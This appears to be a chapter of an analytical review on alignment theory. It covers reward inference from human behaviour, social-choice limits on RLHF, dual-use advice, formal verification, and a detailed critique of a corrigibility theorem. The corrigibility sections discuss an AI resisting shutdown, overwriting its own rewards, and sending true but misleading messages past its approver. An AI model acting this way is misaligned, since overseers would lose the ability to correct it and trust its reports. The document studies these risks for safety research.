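A common assumption is that people make mistakes the same way the owner does in the more forgiving off-switch model, where β measures how error-prone someone is. If Alice's β is 1 and she chooses tea over coffee 88% of the time, tea is worth about 2 more to her. If her β is 0.5, the difference is only about 1, but she still prefers tea. A wrong value of β only rescales the inferred rewards.

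*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires only an upper limit on how much reward each person loses through mistakes. Suppose the rewards for tea and coffee add up to 1, and Alice chooses tea, losing at most 0.1 by doing so. Coffee is then worth at most 0.55, so she can't strongly prefer it. Data from more people can only narrow the possibilities, and with enough variety they can reveal what an ideal person would do even if nobody in the data comes close. But the limits must come from something other than behaviour, and they still allow uninformative answers, such as 0.5 for both drinks.

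### How wrong the assumptions may be

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how large an error a small mistake in the model can cause. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that some tiny mistakes, such as a slightly wrong discount rate (the weight people give to later rewards), can cause very large errors.

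Suppose an inferred reward function gives Alice 90 for entering a certain room and takes away 100 one step later. If she values a reward one step away at 90% of an immediate one, the two amounts cancel, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. For a program that assumes this rate, the reward function fits her behaviour equally well with or without them. But if her true rate is 91%, together they are worth 90 − 91 = −1. If both amounts were a million times larger, the program could infer a reward function that, at her true rate, implies a strong desire to avoid a room she doesn't care about.

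This is a worst-case result about all the reward functions that fit, and a practical method might never choose one with such strange entries. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid the problem, as long as the true one remains among them.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too found that a tiny bias can cause a huge error, but their example requires the bias to affect exactly the actions that someone happened to record. They then proved that, under certain conditions,

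average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of behaviour

The main condition, roughly, is that raising the reward for an option never makes a person less likely to choose it. The number c measures how strongly the data distinguish between reward functions. If c is 0.01, the bound is 200 times the model's error, so a reader needs an estimate of c before relying on the bound. In simulations with common biases and with data from real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

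The two papers are compatible. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which rules out the ambiguity in the room example. Skalse and Abate reply that this assumption fails in most real cases. Whether small mistakes matter therefore depends largely on how tightly designers can restrict the possible reward functions without excluding the true one.

The kind of mistake also matters. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that treating a short-sighted person as merely unreliable gave very poor inferences. Identifying the right kind of irrationality often gave much better ones, even when the degree was wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a mistake about which options people had can be catastrophic. If the coffee machine was broken, Alice's choice of tea reveals nothing about her preferences.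 By contrast, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if people are only slightly mistaken about their goal, the reward function inferred from their behaviour does about as well in new environments as they would.

### Arrow's theorem

Developers train most chatbots partly on the preferences of many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training favours answers with high predicted rewards. When raters disagree, the reward model combines their preferences, much as an election combines votes.

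In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of these conditions:

- **Any rankings:** the rule works whatever rankings people submit.
- **A shared ranking:** the result compares every pair of options and never goes in a circle.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers A to B, the shared ranking puts A above B.
- **Independence:** the order of A and B in the shared ranking depends only on how each person ranks those two.
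- **No dictator:** there is no person whose preferences always prevail.

Majority voting fails the second condition. Suppose three raters rank three answers and also score them out of 10:

| Rater | Ranking | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | B, C, A | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | C, A, B | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | | 24 | 19 | 16 |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer answer A to answer B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each answer therefore loses to another by two votes to one, although each rater's own ranking is consistent.

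Current training methods give up a different condition, independence. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a reward model that could score every answer freely would rank answers by their Borda scores. With full rankings, an answer's Borda score is the number of other answers each rater places below it, added up over all raters. Ranking by Borda score violates independence.

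Suppose each answer gets one point for every answer a rater ranks below it. If three raters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, A wins by 3 points to 2. Now add a paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below B. A gets 2 points from each of its three supporters, for a total of 6. B gets 1 point from each of those three and 2 from each of the others, for a total of 7. B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. This could easily happen because language models produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to near-copies, but someone has to decide which answers count as similar.

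Real reward models cannot score each answer independently, because the same parameters determine all the scores. As a result, they can violate even the unanimity condition by ranking B above A when every rater prefers A. The proof constructs cases where this happens but does not show how common they are. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines which conditions of this kind simple reward models can satisfy.

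### Where Arrow's conditions do not apply

Arrow's theorem is about rankings, which do not show how strongly people feel. If we add up the scores in the table, A comes first, B second and C third. Adding scores never produces a circular ranking, and the totals for A and B do not depend on C. But this method requires one rater's 9 to mean the same as another's, and raters may exaggerate.

Pairwise comparisons do not record how strongly raters prefer an answer. When raters split evenly between two answers, they may all be nearly indifferent or they may be strongly divided. Halpern and colleagues describe models in which two comparisons per rater, instead of one, are enough to tell these cases apart.

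Circles can also disappear if people's preferences are structured. Suppose three answers range from cautious to permissive, and each rater likes an answer less the further it is from their favourite. With an odd number of raters, majority voting then never goes in a circle. The three raters in the table do not fit this pattern, because whichever answer we put in the middle, one of them ranks it last. Disagreements over a single question, such as how cautious to be, may fit the pattern quite well, but disagreements over several questions at once often won't.

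Finally, a chatbot has to produce answers, not a ranking. This alone does not avoid the impossibility, because a similar theorem covers choosing a single winner. But a chatbot can vary its answers. In the example, it could give each answer a third of the time, and no other mixture would beat this one on average. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model towards such mixtures. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers following one randomly chosen person's preferences each time, which gives nobody a reason to misreport theirs. It proves that a single model can match this method's average effects on people. A chatbot can also present several views in one answer or adapt to each user.

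### Is universal alignment impossible?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concludes from these results that "universal AI alignment using RLHF [reinforcement learning from human feedback] is impossible". Mishra reads Arrow's theorem as showing that there is no unique voting rule for training AI democratically. But the theorem shows that no rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, not that several rules are equally good.

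Mishra also relies on the economist Amartya Sen's theorem that a rule cannot always respect unanimous preferences and also let two people each decide a private matter. In Mishra's example, a chatbot can call a political party fascist (1), deny that it is fascist (2) or stay neutral (3). Rater A ranks these 3, 1, 2, and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. A decides between 1 and 3, and B decides between 2 and 3. Answer 2 respects both decisions, and no answer is unanimously preferred to it because B ranks it first, so Mishra is wrong to find an inconsistency here. There would be one if B ranked the answers 1, 2, 3. A's choice would then rule out 1, B's would rule out 3, and 2 would be ruled out because both raters prefer 1 to it.

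Sen's theorem is correct, but it assumes one outcome for everyone, and a chatbot can respect private preferences by answering each user differently. Mishra advises developers to build models for particular groups and to disclose how they combine raters' preferences. This advice is sensible even if universal alignment is possible.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, also start from Arrow's theorem but are much more hopeful. They note that the usual response is to weaken independence, which leaves many reasonable rules, and they recommend deliberately choosing the rule, who gives feedback, and in what form. This seems the better reading. Like the fairness theorems for risk scores, Arrow's theorem shows that developers have to choose, and those who ignore the question still choose a rule by default. The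 choice of raters may matter just as much. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a model trained on labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors does not reflect society's preferences.

In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that no single policy can satisfy the moral constraints of every cultural group. They assume that each group has a consistent view of which actions are acceptable, that at least two groups disagree about some action, and that the system does not refuse to act.

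These assumptions do not imply the conclusion. Suppose a chatbot suggests a dish for a shared meal. One group accepts pork stew or lentil soup, and another accepts only the soup. They disagree about the stew, but a chatbot that suggests the soup satisfies both. The proof must also assume that in some situation no action is acceptable to every group. With that assumption the claim is true, but it follows almost immediately.

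Habib and colleagues also consider degrees of acceptance. Each of N groups gives its favourite action a value of 1 and every other action a low value ε, and needs an average of at least τ. If the system chooses each group's favourite equally often, every group is dissatisfied once N is greater than

(1 − ε) / (τ − ε)

If τ is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, this is 2.25, so three groups are enough. If ε is 0.4, seven are needed, and if ε is 0.5 or more, every group is satisfied however many there are. So in practice it matters how much the groups' views overlap, which the theorem does not address. Habib and colleagues suggest asking people which answers they would accept or veto, instead of which of two they prefer. This would help measure the overlap and would also show whether there was a soup.

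### Advice that attackers can read

Even if a developer knows exactly whom an AI system should help, the system may not know who is asking. Someone might ask a chatbot how a hostile colleague could try to upset them, and a person planning to upset a colleague could ask the same question. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study whether a sufficiently capable AI could find advice that helps only the first person.

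Their model has three players: a defender, an attacker, and an AI that gives advice. The defender and attacker play a single game in which one's gain is the other's loss. Both know the rules, but their computing power is limited, while the AI's is not. The attacker can solve every problem that the defender can. Mattsson and colleagues prove that three conditions cannot all hold:

- **Maximal helpfulness:** in every game, the advice is enough for the defender to work out her best strategy.
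- **Non-maximal harmfulness:** in at least one game, the attacker still cannot work out his.
- **No situational awareness:** both players receive the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

The proof uses the fact that, in almost all such games, knowing one player's best strategy makes the other's much easier to find. Suppose a guard protects one of two doors each night, with goods worth 2 behind the first and 1 behind the second. The guard's best strategy is to choose at random each night, with a two-thirds chance of protecting the first door. An attacker who knows this can find his own best strategy by solving a few linear equations. The theorem extends this reasoning to games too large for the players to solve unaided.

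The theorem uses "harm" in a narrow sense. A guard who follows the advice loses 2/3 a night on average, whichever door the attacker chooses. So the theorem does not show that good public advice leaves defenders exposed, although they lose the benefit of any mistakes the attacker would have made without the advice. The danger is greater when attackers read the advice and defenders do not. The theorem also does not show how much making the advice slightly less helpful would improve safety.

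Mattsson and colleagues get more varied results when the players lack information instead of computing power. In this case, public advice can sometimes help only the defender. Suppose there are four equally likely situations, two in which only the defender could use the truth and two in which only the attacker could. If the AI tells everyone the truth in all four, the defender's average result is 1/2, the same as with no advice. If it reveals the truth only in the two situations that favour the defender, her average rises to 3/4.

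In games where one player's gain is not always the other's loss, an AI that tries to help can make things worse. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker makes only a minor attack if it doesn't know which. An AI that wants to help will announce that the defender is strong when that is true, and the attacker then stays away. But when the AI is silent, the attacker can infer that the defender is weak, and makes a major attack. In the paper's example, the defender's average result falls from 2 to −3.5. An AI that could commit to never commenting would avoid this.

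The model covers one-off encounters and an idealised AI. Real systems can often drop the third condition, for example by vetting users, asking follow-up questions or encrypting advice so that only the defender can read it. Some companies already give only approved organisations early access to their most capable models. But attackers can pretend to be defenders, so these measures work only to the extent that pretending is hard or the developer can check what users say.

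## Assessing proofs that a system is safe

For decades, engineers have used proofs to guarantee that software is secure and reliable. The record shows where these guarantees tend to fail, which helps in judging the newer ones for AI systems.

### A Wi-Fi key installed twice

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network that uses the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the network to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and lets each side verify the other's identity.

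In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack called KRACK. An attacker within radio range could interfere with the handshake and make a device reinstall a key it was already using. Reinstalling the key resets a counter, and the encryption is secure only if the device never uses the same counter value twice with one key. When values repeated, the attacker could read some of the traffic and, on some networks, forge it.

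The properties that He and colleagues had proved still held, because the attacker never learned the key, but their proof did not cover how often a device installs the key. Manufacturers released updates that stop devices from reinstalling keys. The attack had also shown researchers what a new proof needed to cover, and in 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger proved the repaired protocol secure in a more detailed model that includes the counters.

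### Bugs around verified software

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three formally verified distributed systems and found 16, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. The researchers found no mistakes in the verified protocols, so the proofs had worked for the parts they covered.

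The C compiler CompCert shows the same pattern. Its developers proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program does. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs they had found by feeding random programs to compilers. Every other compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. They had earlier found errors in unverified parts of CompCert, but they found no wrong code from the version then in development after about six years of processor time.

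The operating-system kernel seL4 comes with a proof that its code matches its specification. According to Ammann, verified components including seL4 were tested on real vehicles, one of them a manned helicopter, in a US defence research programme and withstood sustained attacks by a "red team" of testers. The proof assumes that the hardware works as described, and it does not cover information that leaks through timing.

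Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. In a call for proposals for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann estimates that verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. AI is quickly reducing the work required. On a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, off-the-shelf language models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in the Dafny language and 27% of those in Lean.

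### The dispute over "provable security"

Most security proofs in cryptography show that anyone who can break a system could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. In 2004 Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that calling this "provable security" misleads people. The proofs depend on the unproved assumption that these problems are hard, and on models that may leave out real attacks. They can also contain errors, as the OAEP proof did.

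Koblitz and Menezes also pointed out that many of the proofs are too weak to justify the key sizes people use. Suppose the hard problem takes 2^80 steps to solve, and the proof turns any attack into a solution that takes 2^40 times as long as the attack. The proof then rules out only attacks of fewer than 2^40 steps, or about a trillion, which a laptop can manage in under an hour.

Oded Goldreich replied that Koblitz and Menezes had misunderstood what theoretical research in cryptography is for. But Mihir Bellare had already written in the 1990s that nobody really proves a scheme secure, and had suggested the term "reductionist security". Ivan Damgård also argued in 2007 that theorists and practitioners both often overlook what the proofs mean in practice.

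The best argument for security proofs is that they force people to define an attack precisely, which lets others find what the definition leaves out. Victor Shoup found the gap in the OAEP proof this way. Researchers also formally analysed drafts of TLS 1.3, which protects most web traffic, and found problems before the standard was final. Koblitz and Menezes were right about the name and the numbers, but most of their criticisms are reasons to read security proofs carefully rather than abandon them.

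### Questions to ask of a guarantee

These cases suggest three questions:

- Which property does the theorem cover? For WPA2 it was the secrecy of the key, and the attack got round it.
- What can happen in the model of the environment? An attacker may have options that the model leaves out, such as measuring how long a computation takes.
- Which parts does the proof take on trust? In the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, these were the connecting code, the specifications and the tools.

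*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that the verified model should correspond to the system as built, and that a reader should be able to trace every assumption. The answers to these questions can still be wrong, so ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme pays a red team to attack the software that its other teams verify.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of designs in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. Each design has three parts:

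- A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave and how its actions affect them.
- A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a reliable upper bound on the chance of a violation, showing that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The world model should cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where it is uncertain, err on the side of caution.

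Suppose the specification for a warehouse robot is that it must never be moving when it touches a person. The robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and takes one second to stop, covering 0.75 metres. One assumption in the world model is that nobody in the warehouse moves faster than 2 metres per second. While the robot is stopping, the gap between it and a person can therefore shrink by at most 2.75 metres. If the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 3 metres, it always stops in time.

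The proof covers every path a person could walk, including untested ones. It doesn't cover someone who runs at 5 metres per second, or who steps out from behind a shelf one metre away. The sensor may also fail. If it misses a person at most once in 10 million approaches, and there are 1,000 approaches a day, the verifier can bound the chance of a moving collision at one in 10,000 per day. This bound depends on the sensor's failure rate, which someone has to measure.

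### Dickson's objections

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that formal verification will not, in the near term, give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats. One of its main examples is a machine that synthesises DNA and comes with a proof that it cannot make anything harmful. Dickson thinks predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people requires simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, and a body has about 36 trillion cells.

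The simulation would also need data about its starting conditions. A multi-year project at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Other threats, such as misinformation, are hard even to specify. A genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so it is unclear whether a specification should forbid it.

Dickson accepts that AI will make proofs easier to find, but expects it to help much less with models and data until it is far more capable, which may be too late. Another objection is that even with a correct proof about a DNA synthesiser, a buyer cannot easily tell whether their machine is the one the proof describes, and the user of a chatbot on a distant server has no machine to inspect. Ammann lists this problem among the programme's open questions.

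### Replies to Dickson

Steve Omohundro, who proposed provably safe systems with Max Tegmark, replied in the comments that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones to be verifiable. He also maintained that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events. Other commenters argued about whether knowing these laws helps. One expected that an unlimited computer could calculate the freezing point of water from the laws alone. Another replied that in practice engineers use different approximations for each problem and choose them using measurements. Both could be right, but a verifier needs approximations that work on real computers.

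Another reply is that Dickson attacks a broader claim than the proposals make. A machine that provably refuses to make any pathogen on a list needs to compare sequences, but it doesn't need to simulate a human body. This is a fair point, and it shows that the specification affects both whether a guarantee is feasible and what it covers. The narrower guarantee is feasible because it covers less, and it would not cover a new pathogen, which would not be on the list.

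Omohundro's most ambitious argument overstates what Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees. He claims that any safety property that actually holds for a system must have a formal proof, but the theorem guarantees a proof only if the property holds in every structure that satisfies the axioms. A program that opens a safe if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture may well never open it, but nobody knows whether the usual axioms are enough to prove that.

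One commenter gave an example that is harder to answer, in which a program could exchange ordinary messages with a remote database and trigger an unknown bug in it. To rule this out, the proof would need a model of every system the program might contact. Proving that a program resists attacks is much easier, because that proof is mostly about the program itself.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a tool that worked at a small scale. It examined a neural network trained to add numbers, wrote a Python program that does the same job, and helped prove that the program adds any numbers correctly. A developer can then use the program instead of the network. But most tasks people use large networks for have no specification as clear as the one for addition.

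Recent evidence supports Dickson's view that specifications are the bottleneck. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies of formal verification for agents built on language models. When models translate plain-language rules into formal ones, the results are usually grammatical but often have the wrong meaning. The only approach already in commercial use is monitoring an agent as it runs, and the guarantees this provides cover only one or a few steps. In one study, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task.

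### What the programme had delivered by late 2026

Safeguarded AI, with a budget of £59 million, is the largest test of these ideas. It cancelled the £18 million part meant to develop machine learning for the purpose and dropped the planned second phase of projects in physical settings such as energy grids. One first-phase team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

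ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several theory projects as finished and others as still running. They are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Ammann reports that in 2026 the programme also began funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. Under the call for proposals, teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify for six weeks, the red team attacks for one week, and everyone reviews the results in the last week.

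The call covers only attacks that work by sending data to a computer, and excludes deception of staff, wrong settings, compromised suppliers and physical leaks. It estimates that the attacks it covers account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would leave most of that cost in place.

By December 2026, the programme had produced theory, models and early tools, but ARIA had not announced an AI system with a quantitative guarantee about its effects on the physical world. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Its change of direction supports Dickson's forecast for the near term, but not the stronger claim that such guarantees are impossible.

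### A theorem about corrigible agents

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* is a good paper to put through every check because it makes ambitious claims and gives full proofs. It defines a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction and shutdown, by five conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. The agent must shut down when asked, not stop people from pressing the off switch, not try to get itself shut down, ensure that any agents it creates are corrigible, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

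The setting is a version of the off-switch game in which the assistant can also send messages to the person who approves its actions. Its reward is a weighted sum of five components:

| Component | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | 7 |
| Switch access | 0, minus any change in the expected chance that the switch works | 5 |
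| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Low impact | Between −1 and 0, depending on how much the state of other things changes | 3 |
| Task | Between −B and B, depending on how useful the result is | 1 |

The weights are invented, but they meet the theorem's conditions when B and the smallest possible impact penalty are both 1. Under the theorem, if the gaps between the weights are large enough, every optimal policy for a single round waits for approval, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages and has no unwanted impact. Within those constraints, it does the task as well as possible.

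The proof that waiting always scores higher than acting at once is simple. Acting at once loses 14 points for deference and gains at most 13 elsewhere (8 for truthfulness, 3 for impact and 2 for the task). This holds whatever the assistant believes and however often the person makes mistakes, whereas the earlier off-switch theorems needed assumptions about both.

### Checking the definitions and the proof

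The part of the proof about waiting is correct. Other parts have problems, which small examples reveal.

The switch component never changes, because the paper defines the "shutdown states" as all the states that can follow an order to shut down, and counts the switch as working if such an order leads to one of them. The switch therefore counts as working even if the assistant has cut the switch's wires. In a single round this does no damage, because an assistant that waits leaves the switch alone anyway. Over many rounds, a person might approve an action without realising that it disables the switch, and this component would not penalise the action.

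The claim about truthfulness is false as stated. A message counts as true only if it matches the real state of the world, which the assistant may not know. Suppose an assistant is 99% sure that some code is safe. Its owner will approve the code only after reading the message "this code is safe". Running the code is worth 1 if it is safe and −1 if it isn't, while refusing it is worth 0. The assistant's options differ in no other way.

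| | Sends the message | Stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 7 | 7 |
| Truthfulness, on average | 4 × (0.99 − 0.01) = 3.92 | 4 |
| Task, on average | 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 | 0 |
| Total | 11.90 | 11 |

The best policy is to send the message, even though it is false 1% of the time. The proof replaces each false message with a true one and leaves the rest unchanged, but an assistant can't do that if it doesn't know which messages are false. Larger weights don't solve this, because under any fixed weights the assistant will still risk being wrong when the risk is small enough.

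One natural repair is to count a message as truthful if it matches what the assistant has observed, so the assistant can say "the code passed my tests". The theorem would then guarantee honesty but not accuracy. The other natural repair is to give truthfulness absolute priority over the task instead of a larger weight. An assistant built that way would say only what it was certain of, so it might say very little.

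### Sorting the assumptions

| Assumption | Kind |
|---|---|
| Training gives the system these five goals, with these priorities | Contains much of the conclusion |
| The assistant cannot overwrite its own rewards | Essential, and hard to test for very capable systems |
| A shutdown order always works | Part of the rules of the game, and testable |
| Some true message always avoids unwanted impact | Essential to the claim about impact, and often false for useful tasks |
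| Any agent that the assistant creates has the same five goals | Essential over many rounds, and partly testable |
| The person orders a shutdown whenever that would be better | Essential to the claim that people benefit, and testable |

The assumption about overwriting rewards is easy to miss. The paper begins by proving that no agent maximising a single stream of reward can be corrigible in every environment of a certain kind. These environments include an action that replaces all later rewards with a higher constant. The paper's own agent avoids the problem because its game has no such action. Nayebi presents the five separate components as the way round the theorem, but the agent still maximises a single number, their weighted sum.

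The last assumption matters because a corrigible assistant can still do harm. In one of Nayebi's examples, an action is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1, but the person approves everything. The assistant waits, tells the truth and carries out the harmful action. An agent that makes thousands of decisions would also have to ask for approval thousands of times, and people asked that often are likely to stop checking.

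### When the learned components contain errors

Developers would have to train the five components, and the results would contain errors. Nayebi bounds the chance that the assistant acts without approval, lies or has unwanted impact in a single round:

chance of failure ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × model error)

Model error is the largest error in the learned score across all possible histories. Planning error is how far the assistant's average score falls below the best possible average. C depends on the gaps between the weights, and is about 2.3 for the weights above. Setting aside the problem with truthfulness, a failure rate below 1% then requires a model error below about 0.001, even if planning is perfect. For comparison, the best possible total score is 12.

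The abstract describes the error as a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem's bound depends on the largest error. Suppose a learned score is exactly right on all but one of a million equally likely histories, and wrong by 10 on that one. Its mean-squared error is only 0.0001, but the theorem's bound on the chance of failure is about 93, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. A system is most likely to make large errors in rare situations, and attackers look for those situations.

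The definition of planning error also uses the true score, which already includes the penalties for breaking the rules. Each unapproved action here lowers the score by at least one point, so an assistant whose average score is within 0.004 of the best possible can take such actions at most 0.4% of the time. Assuming a small planning error is therefore nearly the same as assuming that the assistant rarely breaks the rules.

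The theorem for many rounds is weaker still. It uses a discount rate γ, and it requires each safety margin to exceed

2 × (largest possible score in a round) × γ/(1 − γ)

The margin for low impact is at most the weight on that component. The largest possible score is more than four times this weight, because the three components above it all have larger weights. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. Nayebi gives a limit of up to 1/3, but that calculation does not account for the fact that the other weights must rise too. At 1/9, a reward five rounds away counts about 1/59,000 as much as an immediate one, so the agent hardly plans ahead. For larger γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, but this would also shrink the margins unless someone finds a way to prevent that.

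The bound on failure is proportional to the error, but it grows exponentially with the number of rounds. A late failure barely lowers a discounted score, so a system can score nearly optimally and still fail late. With a discount factor of γ = 0.05, the bound for ten rounds is about 540 billion times the error. If clipping made γ = 0.99 possible, the bound for 1,000 rounds would be about 2.3 million times the error.

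Two other results for many rounds exclude almost nothing:

- A meter that runs from 0 to 1 tracks how much control people have lost. Even if the assistant never fails, the bound on the chance that the meter passes 0.5 within 100 rounds is 99.9%. The proof also assumes that approved actions don't push the meter up on average, although none of the five components refers to it.
- The guarantee that people benefit requires every safe round to have the highest possible value, B, and it then allows no error at all.

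Nayebi also proposes a quick test for agents that someone may have tampered with. It is meant to determine whether the chance of a violation within a limited number of steps is exactly zero. But it estimates this chance from repeated runs and reports "safe" if the estimate is below a quarter, so an agent that misbehaves in 10% of runs would usually pass.

### Verdict

The theorem is weak evidence that any real system would be corrigible. It shows that an assistant will wait for approval if waiting brings more reward than everything else combined could. This holds whatever the assistant believes, but it follows almost directly from the choice of reward. The claim about truthfulness needs repair, and the results for many rounds either apply only to very short-sighted agents or have bounds too loose to use. The theorem doesn't cover the main practical question, which is whether training can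 give a system these priorities. A reader who gave a system built this way a 0.6 chance of being corrigible should keep that estimate close to 0.6.

The design may still be worth trying, because it sensibly ranks safety above usefulness and developers can test each of its five components separately. Nayebi suggests existing measures for all of them, such as factual accuracy for truthfulness, but reports no experiments. Nayebi also calls the framework the first implementable one for corrigibility, which is debatable. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, had already constructed a safety layer, proved that it works in a large set of non-hostile environments, and tested it in a simulator. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, turns nearly any goal into a corrigible version and reports corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models that receive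 the new goal in their prompt.

Several findings would improve the verdict:

- a corrected theorem about truthfulness, preferably one that a proof checker has accepted
- a bound for many rounds that stays useful when γ is close to 1
- experiments in which trained systems keep the five priorities in unfamiliar situations and under deliberate attack, with enough trials to rule out the failure rates that matter
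- evidence that people can review the approvals without starting to accept everything

The verdict would get worse if systems trained this way learned to wait for approval but also to choose true messages that mislead the person giving it. The truthfulness component does not penalise such messages, and the low-impact component does so only if it measures something that the resulting action changes.
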